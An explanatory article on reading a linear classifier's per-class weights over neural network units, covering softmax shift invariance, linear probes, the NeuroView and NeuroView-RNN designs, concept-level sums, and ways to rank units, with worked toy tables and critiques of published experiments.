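# Reading a linear classifier's weights over network units, class by class

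## What does it mean to read a classifier's weights class by class?

A linear classifier assigns an input, which can be any set of numbers such as pixel values or word counts, to one of several classes. It has a list of weights for each class, multiplies the input numbers by those weights, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. When the input consists of the outputs of a neural network's units, the weights form a table with a row for each class and a column for each unit. A person can read the row for "dog" to see which units raise the score for dogs and which lower it. Researchers do this because neural networks are otherwise hard to inspect. Most of a network's weights connect one unlabelled unit to another, while each row of this table belongs to a named class.

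The simplest case has no hidden units. The tutorial site ml4a trains a classifier that maps the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit directly to the ten digit classes, then displays each class's weights in the same 28-by-28 grid as the pixels. The weights for 0 look like a blurry 0, high around the ring and low in the middle, where a 0 has its hole and other digits tend to have ink. This picture is easy to read because everyone knows what a pixel is. Using network units instead of pixels usually improves the classifier but makes its weights harder to read.

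### Units, activations and logits

A neural network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a unit with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and bias 0.5. On the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.87. A sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into an activation of 0.70. The ReLU, a more common choice, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units in the first layer take the raw input, and units in each later layer take the activations of the layer before.

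In image networks, a unit is usually a channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image to produce a grid of values. Giving the unit a single column in a table requires reducing this grid to one number, usually its average or maximum. This step, called pooling, preserves information about how strongly the filter responded but discards where in the image it responded.

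A network that classifies ends in one score per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, so, as the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* slides point out, dividing each by their total will not turn them into probabilities. The softmax function gets round this by raising e to the power of each logit first and dividing afterwards:

probability of class k = e^(logit k) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all classes j)

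Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and this causes much of the difficulty in reading a classifier's weights. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, a class with a logit of 3.2 gets a probability of 0.74 and a class with a logit of 1.2 gets 0.10. The ratio is about 7.4, which is e². Any two classes whose logits differ by 2 have the same ratio, even if the logits are 103.2 and 101.2.

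### The weight table

Write z for the list of activations, one per unit. The classifier computes

logits = Wz + b

where W is the table of weights and b holds one bias per class. Each row of W is a class weight vector. The columns usually run from the earliest layer to the last, so that a plot of one row also shows where in the network the weight lies.

A toy example with four units and three classes is enough for most purposes. Units u1 and u2 are in layer 1, u3 and u4 are in layer 2, and all biases are zero.

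| | u1 (layer 1) | u2 (layer 1) | u3 (layer 2) | u4 (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| cat | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| truck | 0 | 0.9 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

Suppose an image produces the activations (1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 2.0). Multiplying each weight by its unit's activation gives that unit's contribution to the logit, and each row of contributions adds up to the logit of its class.

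| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | logit | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 53.7% |
| cat | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 43.5% |
| truck | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.27 | −1.80 | −1.89 | 2.8% |

The classifier predicts "dog" by a narrow margin. The first table describes the classifier and is the same for every image, while the second applies only to this image.

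### Where such a table comes from

The arithmetic is the same whatever the table's origin, but the origin decides which network the table describes.

The last layer of every ordinary classifying network already contains one such table. Jurafsky and Martin describe a network with one hidden layer as building up a set of features and then running standard multinomial logistic regression (the statistician's name for a linear classifier with softmax) on them. The network actually uses these weights, but they cover only the units that feed the last layer. In a conventional version of the toy network, u3 and u4 would have columns and u1 and u2 would have none, since layer 1 reaches the output only through layer 2. In ml4a's second digit network, which has ten hidden units between pixels and classes, the row for 0 gives higher weights to hidden units whose filters are bright around the outer rim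 and lower weights to those whose filters are bright in the middle. The row for 1 is almost the reverse. We can read the rows this way because the hidden units sit directly on top of the pixels, which lets us look at their filters, but this is no longer possible in a network with fifty layers.

A second way is to freeze a trained network and train a separate linear classifier on its activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed throughout the network. They fitted one probe per layer and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so that training the probes could not change it. In ResNet-50, a deep image network, they pooled each channel to one number. The probes' error on the thousand-class ImageNet task fell almost steadily with depth,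 from 94% at the first block they measured to 31% at the last.

A probe's weights describe what a linear classifier can extract from a network's activations. They don't show whether the network uses that information. In a digit experiment, Alain and Bengio put probes on a small untrained network whose weights were still random, and the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. One could plot and interpret each probe's weights class by class, even though the network had not learned anything about digits.

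Each of Alain and Bengio's probes was trained on a single layer. One can also join the activations of all layers into one vector and train a single probe on it, giving an all-unit classifier with one table of weights for the whole network. The two procedures give different weights because, in a joint fit, the weight on a layer 1 unit depends on what information the layer 2 units already provide. A unit with a large weight in its own layer's probe may therefore have a weight near zero in the joint one.

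The remaining option is to build the network differently from the start. In *NeuroView* (2021), Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk removed the usual last layer, connected every unit in every layer to one wide linear classifier, and trained the network and classifier together from scratch. Their version of VGG11, a fairly small image network, has 2,752 units, so with ten classes of scene the table holds 27,520 weights. *NeuroView-RNN* (2022) applies the same layout to networks that read a sequence step by step. The classifier's input is the network's internal state at every time step, joined in order, so the columns are ordered by time step instead of by layer. In both designs, the weights are part of the network's actual computation, as with an ordinary last layer, and they cover all the units, as with a joint probe. But the classifier's training signal goes directly to every layer and shapes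 the units, so a row from the VGG11 table describes the rewired network and is not evidence about a standard VGG11 trained in the usual way.

The toy table gives weights to both layers, so it could be either a joint probe or a rewired network.

### A weight is relative to the other classes

A unit with a positive weight for dog can still lower dog's probability. The weight on u4 in dog's row is 0.4, so if u4's activation rises from 2.0 to 3.0 and nothing else changes, dog's logit rises by 0.4, to 1.45. But dog's probability falls from 53.7% to 52.3%, because cat's weight on u4 is 0.5 and cat's logit rises more. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, makes the general point that because the classes compete, a large weight on an input need not favour its own class if another class has a larger one.

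The problem goes deeper than competition, since the individual numbers in the table are partly arbitrary. Add the same vector a to every row. Each logit then changes by a·z (the sum of a's entries times the activations), which is the same amount for every class. In the softmax formula this multiplies the top and every term at the bottom by the same factor, e^(a·z), and the factor cancels. No probability changes, on this input or on any other. Here are three versions of the toy table that make identical predictions on every possible image:

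| Version | dog | cat | truck | logits on the example image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 0.4) | (−0.2, −0.4, 1.2, 0.5) | (0, 0.9, −2.7, −0.9) | 1.05, 0.84, −1.89 |
| truck's row subtracted from all | (0.2, −1.4, 4.2, 1.3) | (−0.2, −1.3, 3.9, 1.4) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.94, 2.73, 0 |
| column medians subtracted from all | (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0) | (−0.2, 0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 1.3, −3.9, −1.3) | 0.21, 0, −2.73 |

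In the second version, truck appears to depend on no units. In the third, cat has lost its largest weight, which was on u3, and dog and cat no longer have nonzero weights of the same sign on any unit.

The difference between two rows is the same in all three versions. Dog minus cat, for example, is always (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1). Dog's weight of 0.4 on u4 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself, but the difference does: each unit of activation on u4 raises cat's score by 0.1 relative to dog's. The Edinburgh notes show that with two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors, which is all that ordinary two-class logistic regression fits.

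Training determines which of the shifted versions of the weight table a researcher sees. For each training example, a gradient step on the log-probability moves each class's row along the activation vector. The size of the move is proportional to (1 minus the predicted probability) for the correct class and (0 minus the predicted probability) for each of the others. If the example image shows a dog, these factors are 0.463 for dog, −0.435 for cat and −0.028 for truck. The factors always sum to zero, so plain gradient steps never change a column's total, and whatever common part the rows had at their random starting point remains after training. Alain and Bengio note that training a linear classifier this way is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. But a convex problem can have many equally good solutions, and all the shifted versions of a table have exactly the same loss.

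A penalty on the size of the weights selects one of the equivalent tables. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, worked out which version each penalty selects. A penalty on the squared weights (ridge) makes every column average to zero across the classes. A penalty on their absolute sizes (the lasso) makes zero a median of every column. The original toy table is in ridge form, and the third version is in lasso form. For u3, the squares sum to 10.98 in the original and 15.30 in the third version, while the absolute sizes sum to 5.4 and 4.2, so the ridge penalty is smaller for the original and the lasso penalty is smaller for the third version. A report that cat "does not use" u3 may therefore reflect the choice of penalty. In practice, besides selecting among equivalent tables, a penalty also shrinks the weights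 and so changes the predictions somewhat.

### What readers want from the table

One of the two questions people bring to a table like this is which units drive a class. For dog, u3 has by far the largest weight in the original version, but on the example image it adds only 0.15 to the logit, while u4 adds 0.80, and u1 does the most to separate dog from cat. We therefore have to choose one of these measures before we can rank the units. "Drive" can also mean either that a unit carries information about dogs or that the classifier would answer differently without it.

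The rows of a class table have names, but the columns have only numbers, so even a good ranking of the weights doesn't show what a unit such as u3 responds to. Finding that out takes separate work. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, whose instructions make sense only after someone works out what each stored value stands for. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights and leave out the long tail of small ones, and they say they do not know how much the small weights matter.

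We can also compare classes' weights to see whether similar classes rely on the same units. Barberan and colleagues expect similar classes to have similar distributions of weights, and different classes to have different ones. The original toy table fits this expectation, with dog and cat close together and truck opposed to both, but the third version of the same classifier does not. Even a real resemblance between rows can come from the backgrounds of the images. When ml4a trained its pixel classifier on small colour photographs, the weights for airplanes and ships were both mostly blue around the edges, because both kinds of photograph have sky or water there.

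Two classes can have similar layer profiles, meaning that their weight is spread over the layers in a similar way, and still have weights of opposite sign on the same units. Adding up the absolute weights by layer gives dog 0.7 in layer 1 and 1.9 in layer 2, cat 0.6 and 1.7, and truck 0.9 and 3.6, so all three classes have more weight in layer 2. But on both layer 2 units, truck's weight has the opposite sign to dog's.

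## How can a network be built so that every unit feeds the classifier directly?

In an ordinary network, the class weights cover only the last layer of units. Giving every unit a column in the weight table that the network uses to make predictions requires changing the wiring before training. Barberan and colleagues did this for image networks with NeuroView, which they say creates a "direct, causal link" between each unit's state and the decision.

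### From a standard network to NeuroView

The conversion starts from a standard architecture such as VGG11 and has five steps:

1. Remove the last layer.
2. Take each unit's pre-activation (its weighted sum before the nonlinear function) and pass it through a sigmoid.
3. Pool each channel's grid of sigmoid values to one number by taking the maximum or the mean.
4. Join the pooled numbers from all layers into one vector and connect it to a linear classifier.
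5. Train the layers and the classifier together from scratch.

The layers still feed one another, so the network keeps its depth. VGG11 has eight convolutional layers, with 64, 128, 256, 256, 512, 512, 512 and 512 channels, which add up to the 2,752 columns of its table. The first layer has about 2% of the columns and the last four have 74%. Any total taken over a layer will therefore partly reflect how many channels the layer has.

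Suppose the toy table belonged to a rewired network and the example image showed a dog, so that the training factors are again 0.463 for dog, −0.435 for cat and −0.028 for truck. The classifier's direct push on a unit during training is the sum of each factor times the unit's weight for that class. For u1, a layer 1 unit, this gives 0.463 × 0.2 + 0.435 × 0.2 − 0.028 × 0 = 0.18, so training pushes u1 to be more active on this picture. In an ordinary network, u1 would receive a push only through the layer 2 units that it feeds. Here it also receives the direct push, which depends on its own column in the table. A layer 1 unit that separates dogs from cats in a NeuroView network may have learned to do so because of this extra connection.

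### What the sigmoid does to the units

Barberan and colleagues call the sigmoid values a "soft VQ" code. VQ stands for vector quantisation, which replaces a value with the label of the bin it falls into. A ReLU unit has two natural bins, off when its pre-activation is zero or below and on when it is positive. A hard code would label these 0 and 1, but its gradient is zero on both sides of the step, so the sigmoid replaces it with a smooth function that gradient training can use.

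| Pre-activation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hard on/off code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid code | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Sigmoid codes make the weights easier to compare because every unit has the same possible range, between 0 and 1. With ReLU activations, a small weight on a unit that often reaches 50 can matter more than a large weight on a unit that never exceeds 0.1. With sigmoid codes, no unit can add more to a logit than the size of its weight. But units can still differ in how much of the range they use. If a unit's code stays between 0.48 and 0.52 on every image, its weight will make the unit look much more important than it is.

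The code also discards most of the information about how strongly a unit responds once it is clearly on. Doubling the pre-activation from 4 to 8 changes the code by less than 0.02.

A unit with a pre-activation of zero still passes 0.5 to the classifier. If its weight is 0.4, it adds 0.2 to the logit, even though its ReLU output to the next layer is zero. If every pre-activation in the network were zero, each class's logit would be half the sum of its row of weights, plus its bias. Subtracting 0.5 from every code and adding half of each row's sum to that class's bias would make this unit's contribution zero without changing any prediction. The contributions in a NeuroView table therefore depend on the choice of baseline, unlike the weights.

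Pooling also complicates how the weights are read, because a weight on a mean-pooled channel is partly a weight on how much of the image the pattern covers. For example, a channel with four positions might have pre-activations of −4, −4, −4 and 4, meaning that the filter's pattern appears strongly in one corner of the image. The mean of the four codes is 0.26 and the maximum is 0.98. If the pre-activation were zero everywhere, both would be 0.50. The strong match in one corner therefore gives a lower value than no particular match under mean pooling, but a higher value under maximum pooling.

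### Accuracy and the first case studies

A table of weights is of little interest if the rewired network classifies badly. On Places10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, the results depended heavily on the architecture:

| Architecture | NeuroView accuracy | Standard accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 92.9% | 94.0% | −1.1 |
| ResNet50 | 92.7% | 91.9% | +0.8 |
| AlexNet | 79.6% | 89.6% | −10.0 |

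Rewiring VGG11 and ResNet50 reduces their accuracy little or not at all. For AlexNet, an older and shallower image network, it nearly doubles the error rate, from 10.4% to 20.4%. Some of the case studies read the rewired AlexNet's weights, so their findings apply to a network that makes about twice as many mistakes as the original. Even if a rewired network is as accurate as the original, the two could reach the same answers using different units.

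Barberan and colleagues plotted the weights for "ballroom" in both VGG11 and AlexNet, ordered from the first layer to the last. Readers cannot compare the two plots unit by unit, because the 100th column in one network is unrelated to the 100th column in the other. They can compare how the weights vary across layers, but only roughly, because the networks have different numbers of layers.

They also trained an AlexNet on stylised images, in which an algorithm has repainted the original textures in the style of another picture while leaving the shapes roughly in place. In this network, the early layers had negative weights. Since sigmoid codes are never negative, a negative weight lowers the class's logit on every image, and lowers it more when the unit is more active. The negative weights therefore don't show that the network has learned to disregard the textures and colours that early layers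 detect, even though stylising makes these unreliable. A classifier that disregarded the early layers would give each of their units the same weight in every class, so we have to compare weights between classes to tell whether these units matter.

Other versions of NeuroView classify textures, sounds and objects seen from twelve viewpoints, so the design is not limited to photographs of scenes.

### Adding up the weights by concept

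Barberan and colleagues took the names for their columns from Network Dissection, a method for labelling units. As the Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains, the method finds the areas a unit responds to in the images that strongly activate it. It compares these areas with regions that people have outlined and named, such as "sky" or "bed", and gives the unit the name whose regions overlap best with them. Many units can have the same name, so Barberan and colleagues added up a class's weights over all the units that shared a name.

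For "ballroom", "chequered" had the largest positive sum, which is plausible given the floors and ceilings of ballrooms. The paper's text gives "sky" as the main concept against a ballroom, although "ceiling" is at the very bottom of its chart. The sky result makes sense, since a picture with sky in it is probably not of a ballroom. The ceiling result is harder to explain, because ballrooms have ceilings. Ceilings may be even more typical of some other class, or the units labelled "ceiling" may also respond to something else.

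Such a sum grows with the number of units that carry the label, regardless of what each unit does. Here is an invented example for one class, with 2 units labelled "chequered" and 40 labelled "sky". The last column shows the sums after adding 0.05 to every weight for every class. As before, this raises all logits equally, so it changes no prediction.

| Label | Units | Weight of each | Sum | Sum after adding 0.05 everywhere |
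|---|---|---|---|---|
| chequered | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| sky | 40 | −0.02 | −0.80 | 1.20 |

In the original version, sky is the strongest concept in the row and counts against the class. Each sky unit has a tiny weight, and the sum is large only because there are 40 of them. After the shift, sky is the strongest concept in favour of the class. The chequered sum hardly changes because it has only two units. A shift that has no effect on predictions can therefore greatly change the sum for a label that applies to many units.

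Reporting the average weight per label alongside the sum would show the difference in how many units each label has, and subtracting each unit's average weight over the classes before summing would remove the effect of the shift. Even then, because the codes run from 0 to 1, the sum is only the amount that the logit would gain if every unit with the label went from fully off to fully on. Forty units that share a label need not all turn on for the same photograph, since some may respond to clear blue sky and others to clouds.

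Network Dissection's labels are also limited because they are based on strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different, and the highest activations don't reliably predict them. The sigmoid probably makes this mismatch worse in NeuroView, since its output changes fastest around a pre-activation of zero and hardly at all where the response is strongest. Much of what the classifier receives from a "sky" unit may come from images that contain no sky and activate the unit only weakly. Some units also respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns, so no single label can be right for them.

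Concept bottleneck models avoid the counting problem by training the network to predict named concepts first and then applying a linear classifier to those predictions. According to *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), a concept's importance in such a model depends on the size of its coefficient. "Sky" has one column, so nobody has to add up 40 weights. However, someone must label the training images with the concepts, which makes these models hard to scale, according to the same paper. NeuroView needs no concept labels for training, but its concepts come from a separate procedure that may describe the units poorly.

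### Removing a colour from the images

Barberan and colleagues also removed one colour channel at a time from the images and measured how accurately the network recognised each class. Without the red channel, accuracy on aquariums rose from 91% to 98%. This might confirm that units responding to red count against aquariums.

The test doesn't establish this, because it changes the image rather than the units. Removing red alters the input to every first-layer filter, and therefore to every later unit. All of the network's columns may change at once, and any of them could account for the improvement. A network with quite different weights, or with no direct connections from its early layers, might show the same improvement.

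Another, more ordinary explanation is that photographs without red look bluer and greener, as aquariums do, so the network may have become more likely to answer "aquarium" for any picture. It would then recognise more of the real aquariums but also mistake other scenes for them. An accuracy of 98% on aquarium pictures is compatible with this explanation. To test it, we would need to know how often the network now answers "aquarium" for a ballroom.

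A better test would leave the image alone, change one unit and record what happens to the class. *Linking in Style* (2024) partly does this for the 2,048 units of a hidden layer in ResNet-50. It perturbs one unit at a time, generates an image to match the altered activations, and gives that image to the classifier. It treats a unit as relevant to a class if the class's probability changes by more than 0.15 on average. Most of these units mattered for a single class and a few for several, and some changes altered the predicted class. Unlike removing a colour, this method connects an individual unit to a decision. But the new image can change other units besides the chosen one, so the experiment measures more than the effect of one unit's weight.

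### One block of weights per time step

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a series of measurements or the words of a review, one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it after each item. The common variants GRU and LSTM add gates, which control how much of the old state survives each update. An ordinary recurrent classifier applies its weights only to the state after the last item. To show how earlier steps contribute, *NeuroView-RNN* connects the states at all T steps to the classifier:

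logits = V(1)q(1) + V(2)q(2) + … + V(T)q(T)

Here q(t) is the hidden state at step t after a ReLU, and V(t) is a block of weights with one row per class and one column per hidden unit. Joining the blocks side by side gives one wide table, as in the image version, where each column belongs to a different unit. This network uses the same 32, 64 or 128 hidden units at every time step, so each unit has one column per step.

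Training sets NeuroView-RNN's weights for each step, so the network can learn that step 5 matters and step 6 does not. If every block except V(T) were zero, the classifier would use only the last state, like an ordinary recurrent network. If all the blocks were equal, it would treat every step alike, as networks that average their hidden states do.

The ReLU replaces the sigmoid of the image version, so a hidden unit at zero adds nothing to the logit. For GRUs and LSTMs, whose states lie between −1 and 1, the ReLU also discards the negative half of the range, so states of −0.9 and −0.1 both reach the classifier as zero. The ReLU has no effect on the simple recurrent network in these experiments, because that network uses a sigmoid for its state, which is therefore always positive.

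The table of weights can become very large. Rock, one of the datasets, has four classes and series of 2,844 time steps. With 128 hidden units, an ordinary classifier needs 512 weights and the joined one needs 1,456,128. The design also needs sequences of equal length, because each time step has its own block of weights.

### How accurate is the recurrent version?

The main comparison covers 20 time-series datasets and three kinds of recurrent network (simple, GRU and LSTM). NeuroView has three versions and is compared with six alternatives, three that use the last state and three that average the states. The best NeuroView version beats the best alternative on 14 datasets, loses on 3 and ties on 3. The table shows some of these results, along with results for two other tasks.

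| Dataset | Best alternative | Best NeuroView version |
|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 49.61% | 74.68% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 60.1% | 83.95% |
| Fungi | 75.26% | 99.46% |
| Wine | 79.62% | 100% |
| Rock | 74% | 82% |
| Ham | 81.9% | 80.95% |
| CBF | 99.77% | 98.55% |
| Movie reviews (Word2Vec input) | 91.87% | 90.12% |
| UCF11 (actions in videos) | 72.4% | 78.3% |

Some of the gains are too large to be accidental. They probably arise because the training signal in an ordinary recurrent network travels back from the last step through all the earlier ones and tends to fade or explode, whereas NeuroView-RNN gives every step its own connection to the classifier. The individual results partly support this explanation. On the OliveOil dataset, the ordinary LSTM scored exactly 40% with 32, 64 and 128 hidden units, which looks like a network that gives the same answer every time. The NeuroView LSTM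 scored 90% or more at all three sizes. The comparison therefore partly reflects the failure of the alternatives to train at all.

The smaller differences are harder to trust. *NeuroView-RNN* reports each network's best accuracy from three hidden-state sizes, apparently chosen using the same test accuracy it reports, which inflates the results for every network. On Rock, the ordinary GRU scored 68%, 74% and 64% at the three sizes, and the NeuroView LSTM scored 82%, 74% and 80%. Every accuracy on Rock is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 series, so the lead of 82% over 74% would be four series.

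In the video experiment, a small image network processes 50 frames from each clip and feeds a recurrent network, and the classifier receives the units of both. The NeuroView versions were trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and the ordinary ones with 0.0001, so the six-point gain can't be attributed to the wiring alone.

On movie reviews, the NeuroView GRU was 1.8 to 2.2 points less accurate than the ordinary GRU with all three ways of turning words into numbers. The paper's explanation is padding. Only the first 1,000 words of each review are used, and zeros fill out shorter reviews, whereas the ordinary GRU can stop at the last word.

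*NeuroView-RNN* trains everything from scratch and leaves the use of an already trained recurrent network to future work. It expects a linear classifier on frozen states to do worse, which may well be true. The comparison would still have been useful, because such a classifier would be a probe, and its weights would at least describe states that an ordinary network produces.

### What do the weights on time steps mean?

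With 128 hidden units and hundreds of time steps, there are too many weights to read individually, so *NeuroView-RNN* mostly plots the average weight at each step. If half the units at a step have a weight of 1 and the other half −1, the average is zero, although the classifier may depend heavily on that step. For one dataset with 24 steps, the averages lie between roughly −0.06 and 0.06, while the plots of individual weights use a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's comparison of classes and its test of setting top-ranked time steps to zero both start from these weights.

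Different networks trained on the same data can also differ in which time steps matter. On Chlorine Concentration, which has 166 time steps, the weights for class 0 rose over the last few steps in the GRU, the LSTM and the simple network, but differed in the middle of the series. The late rise may come from the data, since all three architectures show it, while the differences in the middle look more like an effect of the particular network.

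A second experiment used the same architecture, a GRU trained on recordings of insect wingbeats, and changed only the random starting values of the weights that connect one hidden state to the next. Two kinds of starting values gave similar profiles over time, but a third, drawn from a normal distribution, gave a very different one. The paper presents this as a way to find out why a network performs badly, though according to one of its captions the performance was similar. If so, the result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read the weights, because the weights of equally good networks would point to different moments as important for the same class.

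Stacking recurrent layers gives the classifier columns for each layer at each time step. On Rock, GRUs with one to four layers all reached 76%, and the steps with large weights differed between layers. A version that reads the series both forwards and backwards also reached 76%. According to the text, the two directions prioritise different steps, but the plot's caption calls them very similar, so it is hard to conclude anything from the plot.

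The movie reviews raise a different difficulty because each column stands for a position in the text. The 300th word is "the" in one review and "awful" in another, and no fixed weight can suit both. The weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which also carries information about earlier words. In short reviews, if the zeros come at the end, as is usual, the late columns describe the hidden state long after the last word.

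*NeuroView-RNN* still tries to connect the weights with words. It takes the five highest-scoring reviews for each class and looks up the words at the positions with the ten largest weights. Most are pronouns and prepositions, but the others include "bad", "dodgy", "unpleasant" and "pointless" for negative reviews, and "happy" and "perfect" for positive ones. This is weak evidence, because the reviews that the network scores as most negative will contain many negative words, and some will turn up at any ten positions. Looking up ten random positions in the same reviews would be the obvious control.

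In the video network, the weights for one action were positive on average for the image network's channels and mostly negative for the hidden states. The paper suggests that the hidden states may provide less useful information, but the negative signs do not show this. A unit with a large negative weight can be very informative, because its activity is evidence that the action is a different one.

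### Later work

As of October 2026, no group other than the original seems to have published a replication or application of NeuroView or NeuroView-RNN, so the accuracies and case studies rest on the original experiments.

A later design, *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024), also draws on several layers of an image network, but it extracts prototypes from them, which are learned patterns meant to stand for concepts. The classifier's inputs are based on how strongly each prototype appears in an image. In the paper's example, the network recognises a bobcat that PIP-Net, an interpretable classifier with prototypes from a single level, misclassifies as a fox. MCPNet gives a reader fewer things to inspect than a table with a column for every unit, but the reader has to accept the prototypes as a fair summary of the layers.

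*ECG-IMN* (2026), a classifier for electrocardiograms, looks more like the recurrent version. It has a weight for every class, lead and time step, with 12 leads in all, and each logit is the sum of weights times inputs plus a bias. But the weights apply to the raw recording, not to the units of a network. A neural network also generates a new set of weights for each recording, so no class has a single weight vector to read. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have different weights for it.

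## How are the units behind a class ranked?

A class's row of weights can hold thousands of numbers, so readers usually sort the row and look at the top entries. They can sort by weight alone or by weight combined with information about how each unit behaves.

### Ranking one row in different ways

Sorting by absolute weight puts dog's units in the order u3, u2, u4, u1. This order shows only how far the dog logit would move if each unit's activation changed by 1. Sorting by signed weight separates the units that count for dog from those that count against it, so u2, with its weight of −0.5, drops to last place.

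Other rules need data about the activations. Here are some invented figures for the toy units, along with the activations on the example image:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over all images | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean activation on dog images | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Activation on the example image | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

With these figures, the rules give six different orders for dog:

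| Rule | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | u3, u2, u4, u1 |
| Signed weight | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | u3, u4, u1, u2 |
| Absolute weight × standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.04 | u3, u2, u1, u4 |
| Weight × mean activation on dogs | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | u4, u3, u1, u2 |
| Contribution on the example image | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | u4, u1, u3, u2 |
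| Dog's weight minus cat's | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | u1, u3, then u2 and u4 |

Multiplying a unit's weight by the standard deviation of its activation shows how far the logit moves when the unit changes by a typical amount. This product doesn't depend on the unit's scale, which is arbitrary. If u3's activations were ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, the classifier would make the same predictions, but dog's weight on u3 would drop from 1.5 to 0.15 and u3 would fall from first to last by absolute weight. The product would still be 0.45.

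Researchers can also divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before training. If training penalises large weights, this changes the classifier as well as the ranking. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to have much influence, so a penalised classifier tends not to use such units unless researchers rescale them first.

Weight times mean activation gives each unit's contribution to the logit of a typical dog picture, and it ranks u4 first. The standard deviation rule ranks u4 last because u4 hardly varies in this example. It adds about 0.8 to the dog logit whatever the image shows, almost like a second bias.

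By its contribution on the example image, u3 comes only third, because it barely responds to this picture.

None of these rules identifies the unit that separates dog from cat. Subtracting cat's weights from dog's and multiplying by the example activations gives 0.40, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.20 for u1 to u4, which add up to dog's lead of 0.21. Without u1, cat would have the higher logit, even though u1 has the smallest absolute weight in dog's row. Unit u4 contributes the most to dog's logit, but it contributes even more to cat's. Against truck, the same calculation gives 0.20, −0.28, 0.42 and 2.60, so u4 matters most. There may be no single answer to which units make the picture a dog, because the ranking depends on which class dog is compared with.

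Of these measures, only the difference from a rival is the same in all three equivalent versions of the toy table. Subtracting the column medians, for example, reduces u4's contribution to dog's logit from 0.80 to 0. Centred weights can rank units for a class without a chosen rival, because they compare the class with the average of all classes. The original toy table is already centred.

Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2022) ranks the units in the last layer of an image network by weight times mean activation. For each class, it averages each unit's activation over the images that the network assigns to the class, multiplies the average by the class's weight for that unit, and keeps the five highest-scoring units. People then look at the images that activate each unit most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judge whether the unit responds to the object or to something that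 tends to appear with it, such as the background. The ranking saves people from inspecting every unit for every class, but the five can include a unit like u4, which is active on nearly everything.

### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

In language networks, the class is often a grammatical tag such as "noun" or "past-tense verb", and the classifier's input is the network's activations at one word. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced a ranking method for this setting called Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which several later studies reuse.

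They took two kinds of frozen network, one that translates and one that predicts the next word, both built from LSTM layers. They recorded the activations for the words of 20,000 sentences and trained a probe to predict each word's tag by minimising

loss = −(sum of log-probabilities of the correct tags) + λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The two penalties together form the elastic net. The absolute penalty drives many weights towards zero, which picks out individual units. When several units are highly correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the rest, whereas the squared penalty spreads the weight among them. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected some properties to depend on a few specialised units and others on large groups.

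The ranking then proceeds as follows:

1. For each tag, sort the units by absolute weight.
2. Take the top units that together hold 1% of the tag's total absolute weight.
3. Pool the units taken for all the tags and put them at the start of the ranking.
4. Raise the percentage a little, repeat, and add any new units to the end, until the ranking includes every unit.

In the toy table, u3 enters first because it holds 58% of dog's absolute weight, 52% of cat's and 60% of truck's. u4 follows at 53%, when cat needs a second unit, then u2 at 58%, for dog, and finally u1 at 92%. Subtracting the column medians leaves the classifier the same, but u1 then holds two thirds of cat's absolute weight, so it enters at the first step with u3. The elastic net selects a version somewhere between these two, depending on the balance of its penalties.

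Using absolute weights makes sense for these networks because LSTM activations can be negative. Unit 1902, which Dalvi and colleagues display, is strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated". A negative weight on this unit would raise the past-tense logit for "misappropriated", but sorting by signed weight would list the unit as evidence against the past tense.

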